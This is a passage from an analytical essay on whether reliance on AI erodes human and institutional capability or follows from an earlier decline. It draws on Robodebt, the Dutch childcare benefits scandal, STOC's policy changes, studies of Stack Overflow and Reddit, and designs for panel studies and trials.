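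Some individuals won their appeals, but the scheme continued. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted the results in those cases and did not appeal, although an appeal would have led to a more public ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers had little chance of learning about them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but officials misled the office about the legal advice.

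The correction came from outside the department. Recipients shared their stories online, journalists reported them, and Victoria Legal Aid took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that one applicant's debt, Deanna Amato's, was unlawful. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. After the royal commission reported in 2023, Australia replaced the tribunal and brought back the Administrative Review Council. So at least some of the lost capacity could be restored, which Sahoo's equation for capacity does not allow.

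### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority settles the final amount later. Under the authority's reading of a 2005 law, parents who could not document a small part of their costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often many thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years. Neither the rule nor the court's support for it depended on an algorithm. In 2013, news that a Bulgarian gang had defrauded the benefits system led politicians to demand a tougher response.

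From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to decide which applications officials should examine. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that officials examining a high-scoring application received no explanation of the score. They still made the decision but could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. Human review therefore provided much less protection than it seemed to.

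The model was only part of the cause. In one of the best-known cases, about 300 families came under suspicion because human investigators thought their childminding agency was fraudulent. Without the model, the authority would still have ruined some families. The model probably led the authority to apply its harsh rule to more people with foreign backgrounds, and made the reason harder to see.

People inside and outside the authority recognised the injustice well before it ended. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers set her memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. The National Ombudsman also published a critical report in 2017. The lawyer Eva González Pérez kept bringing cases, two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and reporters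 at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws obtained documents. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

In both countries, someone in the government had identified the error years before the government corrected it. The staff might have done very well on a test of their knowledge. But epistemic capacity also includes an institution's ability to change what it does based on what one person knows, and that ability failed.

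Both scandals support a modest version of claim 3, since automation removed a check in Australia and made one less useful in the Netherlands. They are weaker evidence for claim 2. The Australian department wanted savings and the Dutch authority wanted to catch fraud, and a stronger agency might have wanted the same. Weak checks probably had less effect on the decision to automate than on how far the automation went and how long it lasted. On claim 1, the closing of the Administrative Review Council was a real loss that came before the automation, but nobody has shown that either government would have corrected such an error sooner in 1985. Courts and journalists eventually exposed both failures. Where those institutions are too weak to do so, similar failures may have gone undocumented.

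### A conference that changed its rules

Some institutions have adapted within months. STOC is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and researchers' careers depend partly on getting papers into it. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee feared that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly, and that speakers could not answer basic questions about their own results.

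Its 99 members debated the problem and voted for new rules for the 2027 conference. Nobody may author more than five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, though STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose any substantial use and every listed author to be human. Authors must also record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear and give the talk in person, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

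The rules are meant to make sure that someone understands the result, not to reduce the amount of work that authors give to AI. The same distinction seemed to matter in Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers.

Checks in the field were imperfect before AI. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, describes departments that increasingly counted papers instead of reading them, and quotes the joke that "Deans can't read but they can count." As a department chair, Fortnow asked each job candidate to submit a single paper so that colleagues would have time to read it, and was not sure that they always did. AI has made paper counts even less useful. It has also made recommendation letters less informative, since many now seem to be AI-generated. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly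 whether the candidate understands them. The weakness existed before AI and AI made it worse, as the decline-first view would predict, but people in the field noticed and responded.

It is too early to say whether the response works. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without limits. STOC's public list shows 1,665. Watching every video once, at 20 minutes each, would take 555 hours, and reviewers do not have to watch any. The committee describes the rules as experiments, and authors will not receive decisions until February 2027. FOCS, the other leading conference, is still asking researchers how it should change, according to Scott Aaronson's introduction to Braverman (2026), *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*.

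STOC is also an unusually favourable case. The experts on its committee set its rules, can recognise a bad talk, and suffer directly when the conference gets worse. A welfare department has none of these advantages if its managers want savings and the people it harms have little influence over them.

### Safeguards that need capable people

Most proposals for controlling automated decisions include appeals, audits or human review. Each needs someone who can recognise a wrong decision, and Robodebt shows that the practice may continue even after a successful appeal unless someone also has the power to stop it. If the decline-first view is right, there may already be too few such people.

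Sahoo makes this objection to several standard safeguards, including public registers where people can challenge an AI's decisions. These safeguards need maintenance, expert auditors, and challengers with enough standing for officials to listen, all of which become scarce as institutions weaken. Sahoo adds that a register can make matters worse through "legitimacy laundering", where officials cite it as proof of accountability and delegate still more, even if hardly any challenges succeed.

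Sahoo proposes protected capacity instead. Institutions that work on prevention would have constitutionally guaranteed budgets that could not be spent on crises and that only a supermajority could change. Some important decisions would require human deliberation even if an AI could make them faster, so that people stayed in practice. In Sahoo's simulations, an institution without safeguards passes the point of irreversibility after about 18 years. Standard safeguards delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets delay it to about 38.

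These dates are less informative than they look. The main text of the same paper gives 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 with the standard ones, so the standard safeguards could add anywhere from 5 to 20 years. The printed equations contain no term for safeguards. If capacity shrinks by a constant proportion each year, extending the time from 18 years to 25 requires cutting the yearly loss by a little over a quarter, and extending it to 38 requires cutting the loss by about half. Sahoo offers no evidence that a register or a protected budget would reduce the loss by either amount.

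The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much a poor start would matter. Suppose an institution begins with 30% less capacity and decline becomes irreversible at a tenth of full capacity. It would reach that point after about 15 years without safeguards, 21 with the standard ones and 32 with protected budgets. On these numbers, the standard safeguards add more time than the poor start takes away. But this assumes that a weak institution would run its safeguards as well as a strong one, which someone who thinks decline came first would doubt. If nobody competent read the register, the institution would still reach that point after about 15 years.

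Protected capacity has a similar problem at an earlier stage, because only a capable political system can create it. The temporary ban on AI advice in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues also needs a capable regulator. In the United States, the bias towards the status quo that Gilens and Page describe would make a constitutional guarantee for prevention budgets harder to adopt, but would help preserve it once it was in place.

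In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo extends the objection to public consultations, boycotts and elections, which cannot protect a culture if people do not recognise what they have lost. Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot and advised by independent experts, with binding authority over the kinds of AI system that may influence culture. Their members would come from the same public that supposedly cannot recognise the loss, so the objection still partly applies. The plan would also require approval before anyone could deploy a new kind of system. This part may be less vulnerable to the objection, because a system would stay out of use if the assembly did nothing.

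Defaults of this kind need less vigilance than appeals do. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, so no reviewer has to decide whether the omission is suspicious. If Australian law had clearly barred the department from demanding money until it had evidence of what a person earned in each fortnight, it could not have sent most Robodebt letters, even if no staff member had questioned the arithmetic. If tribunal decisions had to be published, one recipient's lawyer could have used another's victory. Someone still has to write such rules and a court has to enforce them, but that takes a few capable people in a few places, while human review needs capable people at every desk for as long as the system runs.

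## Study designs that can tell the two directions apart

A survey that measures people's AI use and thinking skills at the same time can't show which came first. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, recruited 666 people in the UK through social media and asked how often they used AI tools and how much remembering and problem-solving they left to digital devices. The survey also measured critical thinking, partly through self-ratings. Heavier AI users scored lower, and Gerlich concludes that AI tools weaken critical thinking because people offload their thinking onto them.

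This conclusion fits the delegation-first view, but someone who holds the decline-first view can reverse it, since people who already found critical thinking difficult had more reason to use AI. In one of Gerlich's analyses, offloading accounts for about 60% of the link. But Gerlich measured everything only once, so the same numbers would fit equally well if poor thinking led to offloading and offloading led to AI use. Age could also explain the link. People aged 17 to 25 used AI more and scored lower than older people, and the published regression adjusts for education but lists no adjustment for age.

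The strength of the link is uncertain too. The article gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one place and −0.68 in another. In September 2025 the journal replaced a table that had duplicated another, and *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) states that this did not affect the conclusions. The corrected article still gives identical figures for education's link with critical thinking and its link with how often people do "deep thinking activities", a different measure. Almost half the participants had doctorates, so they were hardly typical of the UK population. Even a flawless survey of this kind could not establish the direction of the link.

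### How selection creates a gap

Selection is a difference between AI users and other people that existed before the users started using AI. A made-up example shows how large a gap it can produce.

Suppose 500 people score 40 on a thinking test and another 500 score 60. A chatbot then arrives, and 60% of the low scorers and 20% of the high scorers become heavy users. The heavy users are 300 low scorers and 100 high scorers, so they average 45. The other 600 people average 53.3. A survey would show a gap of 8.3 points even though AI had not changed anyone's score.

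Now suppose heavy use does lower each heavy user's score by 3 points. Their average falls to 42 and the gap grows to 11.3, so a researcher who attributed the whole gap to AI would overstate the loss almost fourfold. A researcher who had also tested everyone before the chatbot arrived would correctly find that heavy users' scores fell by 3 points and the others' stayed the same.

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if the two groups' scores were already diverging. Suppose the low scorers would have lost 2 points between the tests anyway, perhaps because of their phone habits. Low scorers make up three-quarters of the heavy users but only a third of the others, so the comparison would now show a loss of 3.8 points instead of 3. The researcher would need at least one earlier test to detect the existing trend.

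### Panel studies

A panel study measures the same people more than once, which lets a researcher test both directions with the same data. The usual method is a cross-lagged panel model. In its simplest form it has two equations:

later skill = a × earlier skill + b × earlier AI use

later AI use = c × earlier AI use + d × earlier skill

If b is negative, people who used AI more ended up with less skill than others who started at the same level, as claim 3 (that delegation lowers capacity) predicts. If d is negative, people with less skill later used AI more, which is close to claim 2 (that lower capacity causes more delegation). Both can be negative at once.

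Stable differences between people can produce a false result. Suppose luck raises or lowers the scores of the same 1,000 people. Someone who scores 50 may normally score 40 and have had a good day, or normally score 60 and have had a bad one. Among people who score 50, three-quarters of the heavy users normally score 40, compared with a third of the others. On the next test, these heavy users will average 45 and the others 53.3. Earlier AI use then predicts lower later scores among people with the same earlier score, even though AI use had no effect on anyone's score.

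Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, explains a random-intercept version of the model, which deals with this by estimating each person's usual level across all the waves and analysing only the departures from it. Researchers can use it to test, for example, whether someone who used AI more than usual in March did worse than usual in September. It can't remove the effect of a cause that changes over time, such as an exam season that increases AI use and then leaves students exhausted. It needs at least three waves, and often more. In *Student engagement and self-regulated learning across standard and AI-enhanced flipped learning*, an ordinary cross-lagged model linked students' engagement in week 1 to how well they managed their own learning in week 6. The link disappeared in a random-intercept model, but that model had only three waves and ran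 into estimation problems, so neither result is secure.

The random-intercept model also sets aside stable differences between people, which is a drawback for this dispute. If weak readers have always been more willing than strong readers to let someone else do the thinking, the model excludes that difference and tests only whether people delegate more after a dip in their own skill. The decline-first view is mostly about people and institutions that start low and stay low, so testing it requires a study that measures them before they have AI.

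The panel studies published so far disagree even about whether AI use goes with better or worse outcomes:

- **Medical students.** Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 students through 12 months of hospital training with an AI diagnosis system, and measured them at the start, middle and end. Students who used the system more had higher critical thinking scores six months later (coefficients of 0.234 and 0.218 for the two intervals). The reverse links were also positive but weaker (0.089 and 0.076), and the second could be due to chance.
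- **Musicians.** *Deliberate practice in the age of artificial intelligence* covers conservatory students over three waves. AI-assisted practice predicted better management of their own learning (0.31), which in turn predicted more AI-assisted practice (0.24).
- **Doctoral students.** Among 356 PhD students at nine Chinese universities, surveyed three times between March 2024 and January 2025, greater dependence on AI predicted less confidence in their academic ability (−0.17 to −0.24) and less innovation (−0.25 to −0.27).

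A coefficient of 0.234 means that a student whose AI use was one standard deviation higher later scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, given the same earlier score. Taken at face value, the medical results contradict both views, since students who used AI more later thought better, and better thinkers later used AI more. But senior doctors supervised these students and could correct them when they trusted the system too much. Yang, Deng and colleagues doubt that the result would hold without supervision. All the students had the system, so we don't know how much their critical thinking would have improved in a year of training without it. The study also used the ordinary cross-lagged model, in which stable differences between students can bias the estimates.

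The negative results for doctoral students concern dependence, which may explain much of the contrast, since a student can use an AI system often and still question it every time. None of the three studies measured how many of an AI's mistakes people accepted, which would better indicate how deeply they delegate.

Researchers have also studied the decline-first direction less. *Differentiation under pressure*, a study of graduate students, observes that most research treats critical thinking as a consequence of dependence on AI rather than something that precedes it. As an exception, Kong, Dong and colleagues, in *From cognitive need to problematic use*, surveyed 452 university students in two waves to test whether those who enjoy thinking less are more prone to problematic AI use. A two-wave survey can measure the supposed cause before the effect, but it can't separate a person's usual level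 of either one from a change in it.

### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has public records from years before ChatGPT, so it is a good place to see how much a measure's trend before the change, or pre-trend, matters.

The simplest comparison, between totals before and after ChatGPT's release, ignores any decline already under way. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counts 543,533 answers before the release and 425,391 after it, and attributes the 22% fall to ChatGPT. But weekly posts on the site had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or roughly 7,000 a year, according to *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). In the six months after ChatGPT's release, they fell to about 40,000.

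The earlier decline explains only a small part of the drop in weekly posts. Another six months of it would have removed about 3,500, less than a fifth of the 20,000 that disappeared. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the drop as more than five years' worth of the earlier decline, though their figures imply about three.

To test whether ChatGPT caused the fall in posts on Stack Overflow, the researchers compared the site with four similar ones. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users could not easily access ChatGPT. The other two were for university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, so a holiday or slump that affects all five sites cancels out. Relative to the comparison sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average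 over the six months and by about 25% by the end of April 2023.

The method assumes that the sites would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. An earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), allowed each site its own straight-line trend and found an average effect of 16%, almost the same. The older decline therefore doesn't explain the result. The margin of error is wide, however, at roughly 5% to 24%. And because only one site was in the affected group, the method would attribute to ChatGPT anything else that affected only Stack Overflow that winter.

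Posts on the site fell more for widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had more training material, and this supports the link to ChatGPT. The evidence from individuals is weaker. In a 2023 survey, developers who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than similar developers who didn't, but this is a one-off survey with the same weakness as Gerlich's.

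Fewer posts do not necessarily mean less knowledge, because both before and after 2022 programmers may have stopped asking questions that the site had already answered. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little change in how readers rated posts, but experienced users had also cut back, so the loss was not just beginners' questions. Later data suggest a shift towards harder questions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the advanced share rose from about 13% to 58%.

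*Coding Alone?* follows the same developers over time on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It finds that the link between how much they produce and how much they take part in public review and discussion has weakened. This finding leaves open whether they now exchange the same knowledge privately.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow as evidence that AI has already harmed collective knowledge. That is a reasonable reading of the period after November 2022, at least for knowledge people share in public. But the site had already lost nearly half its activity by then, so it also fits the claim that decline came first. The decline-first view would also need evidence that the earlier decline made programmers turn to ChatGPT faster, and nobody has shown this.

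### Wikipedia and Reddit

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker than its reputation suggests. For *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write its own encyclopedia articles for the titles of 2,206 popular, recently created Wikipedia pages. They then compared pages that closely resembled GPT-3.5's version with pages that did not, over the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Among pages up to six months old, the similar ones lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the dissimilar ones. They also lost about 7 monthly edits relative to the dissimilar ones, but that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

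Most of this gap appeared because activity rose on the dissimilar pages, while it hardly changed on the similar ones. Concluding that ChatGPT drew readers away therefore requires assuming that the similar pages would otherwise have gained too. That is doubtful. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so pages about later events were probably more likely to count as dissimilar, and a busy year for news could have raised their views. Acemoglu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Wikipedia study, write that both reading and "generation" of articles fell where ChatGPT is a good substitute, but the result for edits doesn't support that much confidence.

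Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used a more thorough check for pre-trends. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects like law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities, then repeated the analysis for 66 pretend launch dates from before ChatGPT existed. Since nothing had launched on those dates, any "effect" had to come from the two groups already drifting apart.

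The check mattered most for communities where people ask questions out of curiosity. Their posts fell by 18% relative to the hobby groups after ChatGPT's release, a result that would be very unlikely by chance, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5%, and Ibrahim and Zaki say that their data rule out any fall larger than 3.4%. That is probably too confident, because the pretend launches produced "effects" of between −12% and +10% in the same communities.

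Their results don't overturn the Stack Overflow finding, because Stack Overflow broke sharply from its earlier trend, while Reddit's curiosity communities continued on theirs. Researchers need the earlier data to tell whether a pre-trend accounts for all of a supposed AI effect or very little of it.

The same test works for people and offices that adopt AI at different times, with late adopters serving as the comparison group until they adopt. If the delegation-first view is right, early and late adopters should follow similar paths until the early ones get AI and start to fall behind. If the decline-first view is right, those who go on to delegate most deeply should be getting worse before they adopt AI. A researcher would have to adjust for the quality of the tool, since some of the first people to delegate deeply, such as Anthropic's own researchers, were highly skilled.

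### Bans, outages and staged roll-outs

A natural experiment is an event that changes who has AI for reasons unrelated to their skill. One occurred in Italy in 2023, when the country's data protection authority acted against OpenAI and ChatGPT was unavailable there for most of April. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) summarises a study that found developers in Italy became less likely to release new software on a given day, compared with developers in other countries.

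The slowdown during Italy's ChatGPT ban shows that developers had come to rely on the tool, but not that they had lost any skill, because anyone works more slowly without a useful tool. It would be better to compare their pace during the ban with their own pace before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If they returned to their old pace, they had lost only the tool. If they fell below it, they might have lost skill, or they might have been busy looking for a replacement. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, which left little time for skills to fade. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also cite evidence that Italians got around the ban with VPNs and Tor, which hide a user's location.

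Service outages are shorter but come without warning, and they affect skilled and unskilled users alike. They could show how deeply an office delegates. Suppose the housing office made errors in 10% of files before it had a model and 5% with it. An error rate of 10% during an outage would mean that staff were as good as ever without help. A rate of 18% would suggest a loss of skill, although panic and a backlog could also cause mistakes. If the rate rose from one outage to the next over several years while workloads stayed the same, the evidence for a loss would be stronger. The method works only where people can't switch to another company's model.

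School bans are harder to interpret. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the policy that May, but students could still use it at home. A school might also ban chatbots because its students were already copying from them, in which case a comparison with other schools would pick up the earlier problem as well as the effect of the ban.

In a staged national roll-out, students who are still waiting can in principle serve as the comparison group. Estonia's AI Leap programme, for example, was planned to start in September 2025 with about 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades and to reach vocational schools a year later. But vocational students differ from those in academic schools, so it would be better to choose by lot which schools of the same type go first.

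Free chatbots would weaken even that design. Suppose 90% of students in the early schools use AI for their homework, but so do 60% of those still waiting. The programme has changed the behaviour of only 30% of students. If using AI lowers a student's score by 3 points, the average difference between the schools will be 0.9 points, and the study will need about eleven times as many students to detect it as it would if the programme changed every student's behaviour. A roll-out could still show whether a school's choice of tool matters, for example if the early schools received a tutor that withholds answers.

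### A trial that tests both directions

The randomised trials of skill loss gave some people AI and tested them without it afterwards, so they address claim 3. Claim 2 also requires a change in people's skill before they get AI. A single trial could address both claims. Suppose a government is about to introduce a ranking model in its housing offices and is willing to do so in stages.

1. **Test staff before they have the model.** Each caseworker checks a batch of invented files with planted errors, without AI. Two or three rounds over the previous year would show whether performance was already falling.
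2. **Train half of them.** A random half of the caseworkers in each office learn to spot errors in files. This raises their starting level for reasons that have nothing to do with their schooling or motivation.
3. **Stagger access.** Lots decide which offices get the model in the first year and which wait until the second.
4. **Record depth of delegation.** The offices log how many files staff leave to the model, how often they change its ranking and how many planted mistakes they accept. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends this kind of record, because hours of AI use don't show which parts of the thinking a person has handed over.
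5. **Take the model away and retest.** After a year, everyone checks new files without AI. A second test after three weeks of unaided work would separate a skill that is merely rusty from one that is lost.

The two views predict different results at most of these steps:

| Measure | Delegation-first view | Decline-first view |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before access | Steady, or falling by much less than they do later | Already falling |
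| Who delegates most deeply | Starting scores make little difference | Low scorers hand over more and accept more mistakes |
| Effect of the early training | Trained and untrained staff delegate about equally | Trained staff delegate less, or check more |
| Retest without the model | Staff with the model do clearly worse than those still waiting | Little or no extra loss is needed |

If both views are right, low scorers will delegate more deeply and lose more, so the gap between low and high scorers will widen in the offices with the model. If neither is right, scores will be steady beforehand and the two sets of offices will do equally well at the end. The trial could not show whether a whole society had declined before AI, because it covers only one kind of work.

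Luck can distort the comparison of low and high scorers. Some people score low on the first test through bad luck and will do better on the next one even if the model harms them. The researchers should therefore compare low scorers who have the model with low scorers who don't, rather than with their own earlier results. The test must also be easy enough that weak staff still have room to get worse. Other likely problems are caseworkers who use a private chatbot while they wait, staff who leave before the retest, and people who put in little effort because the files are not real. Paying for accuracy would help with low effort.

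The trial would also have to be fairly large. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example, a trial of about 350 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 3 points. Testing whether low scorers lose 3 points more than high scorers would take about 1,400 people. Randomizing whole offices rather than individuals would raise both numbers, because colleagues tend to resemble one another.

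Baselines are getting harder to find. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Researchers starting now can still test people before they get a particular tool at work, but seldom before they have used any AI. Old exam results and personnel records may be the only measures of what many people could do without it. Researchers would also learn little from a one-year trial about new recruits who never learn to do the work unaided, and would need to follow them for much longer.

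### Why comparisons between countries are weak

Claim 4, that the starting level changes the long-run outcome, is about societies, but there are too few countries to test it by comparing them. Ibrahim and Zaki faced a similar limit with 26 advice communities. They calculated that they could reliably detect only a fall of about 14% or more, and more months of data would not have helped, because the noise came from slow drift in each community.

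Comparing countries has the same problem. Suppose a researcher divides the 38 OECD countries into 19 that delegate heavily and 19 that don't, and the standard deviation of countries' changes in reading scores is 12 points. The researcher could reliably detect a difference between the two groups only if it were at least about 11 points, which is more than half a year of schooling. The average OECD reading score fell by about 14 points in total between 2022 and 2025. Testing Claim 4 also requires comparing countries that started high with countries that started low, and for that the difference would have to be at least about 22 points.

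The countries that use AI most are also richer and have different schools, jobs and phone habits, and a researcher can't adjust for all of these differences with only 38 countries. A single country may have hundreds of schools or housing offices that share a language and laws and went through the same pandemic, and its government can draw lots to decide which of them delegate to AI.
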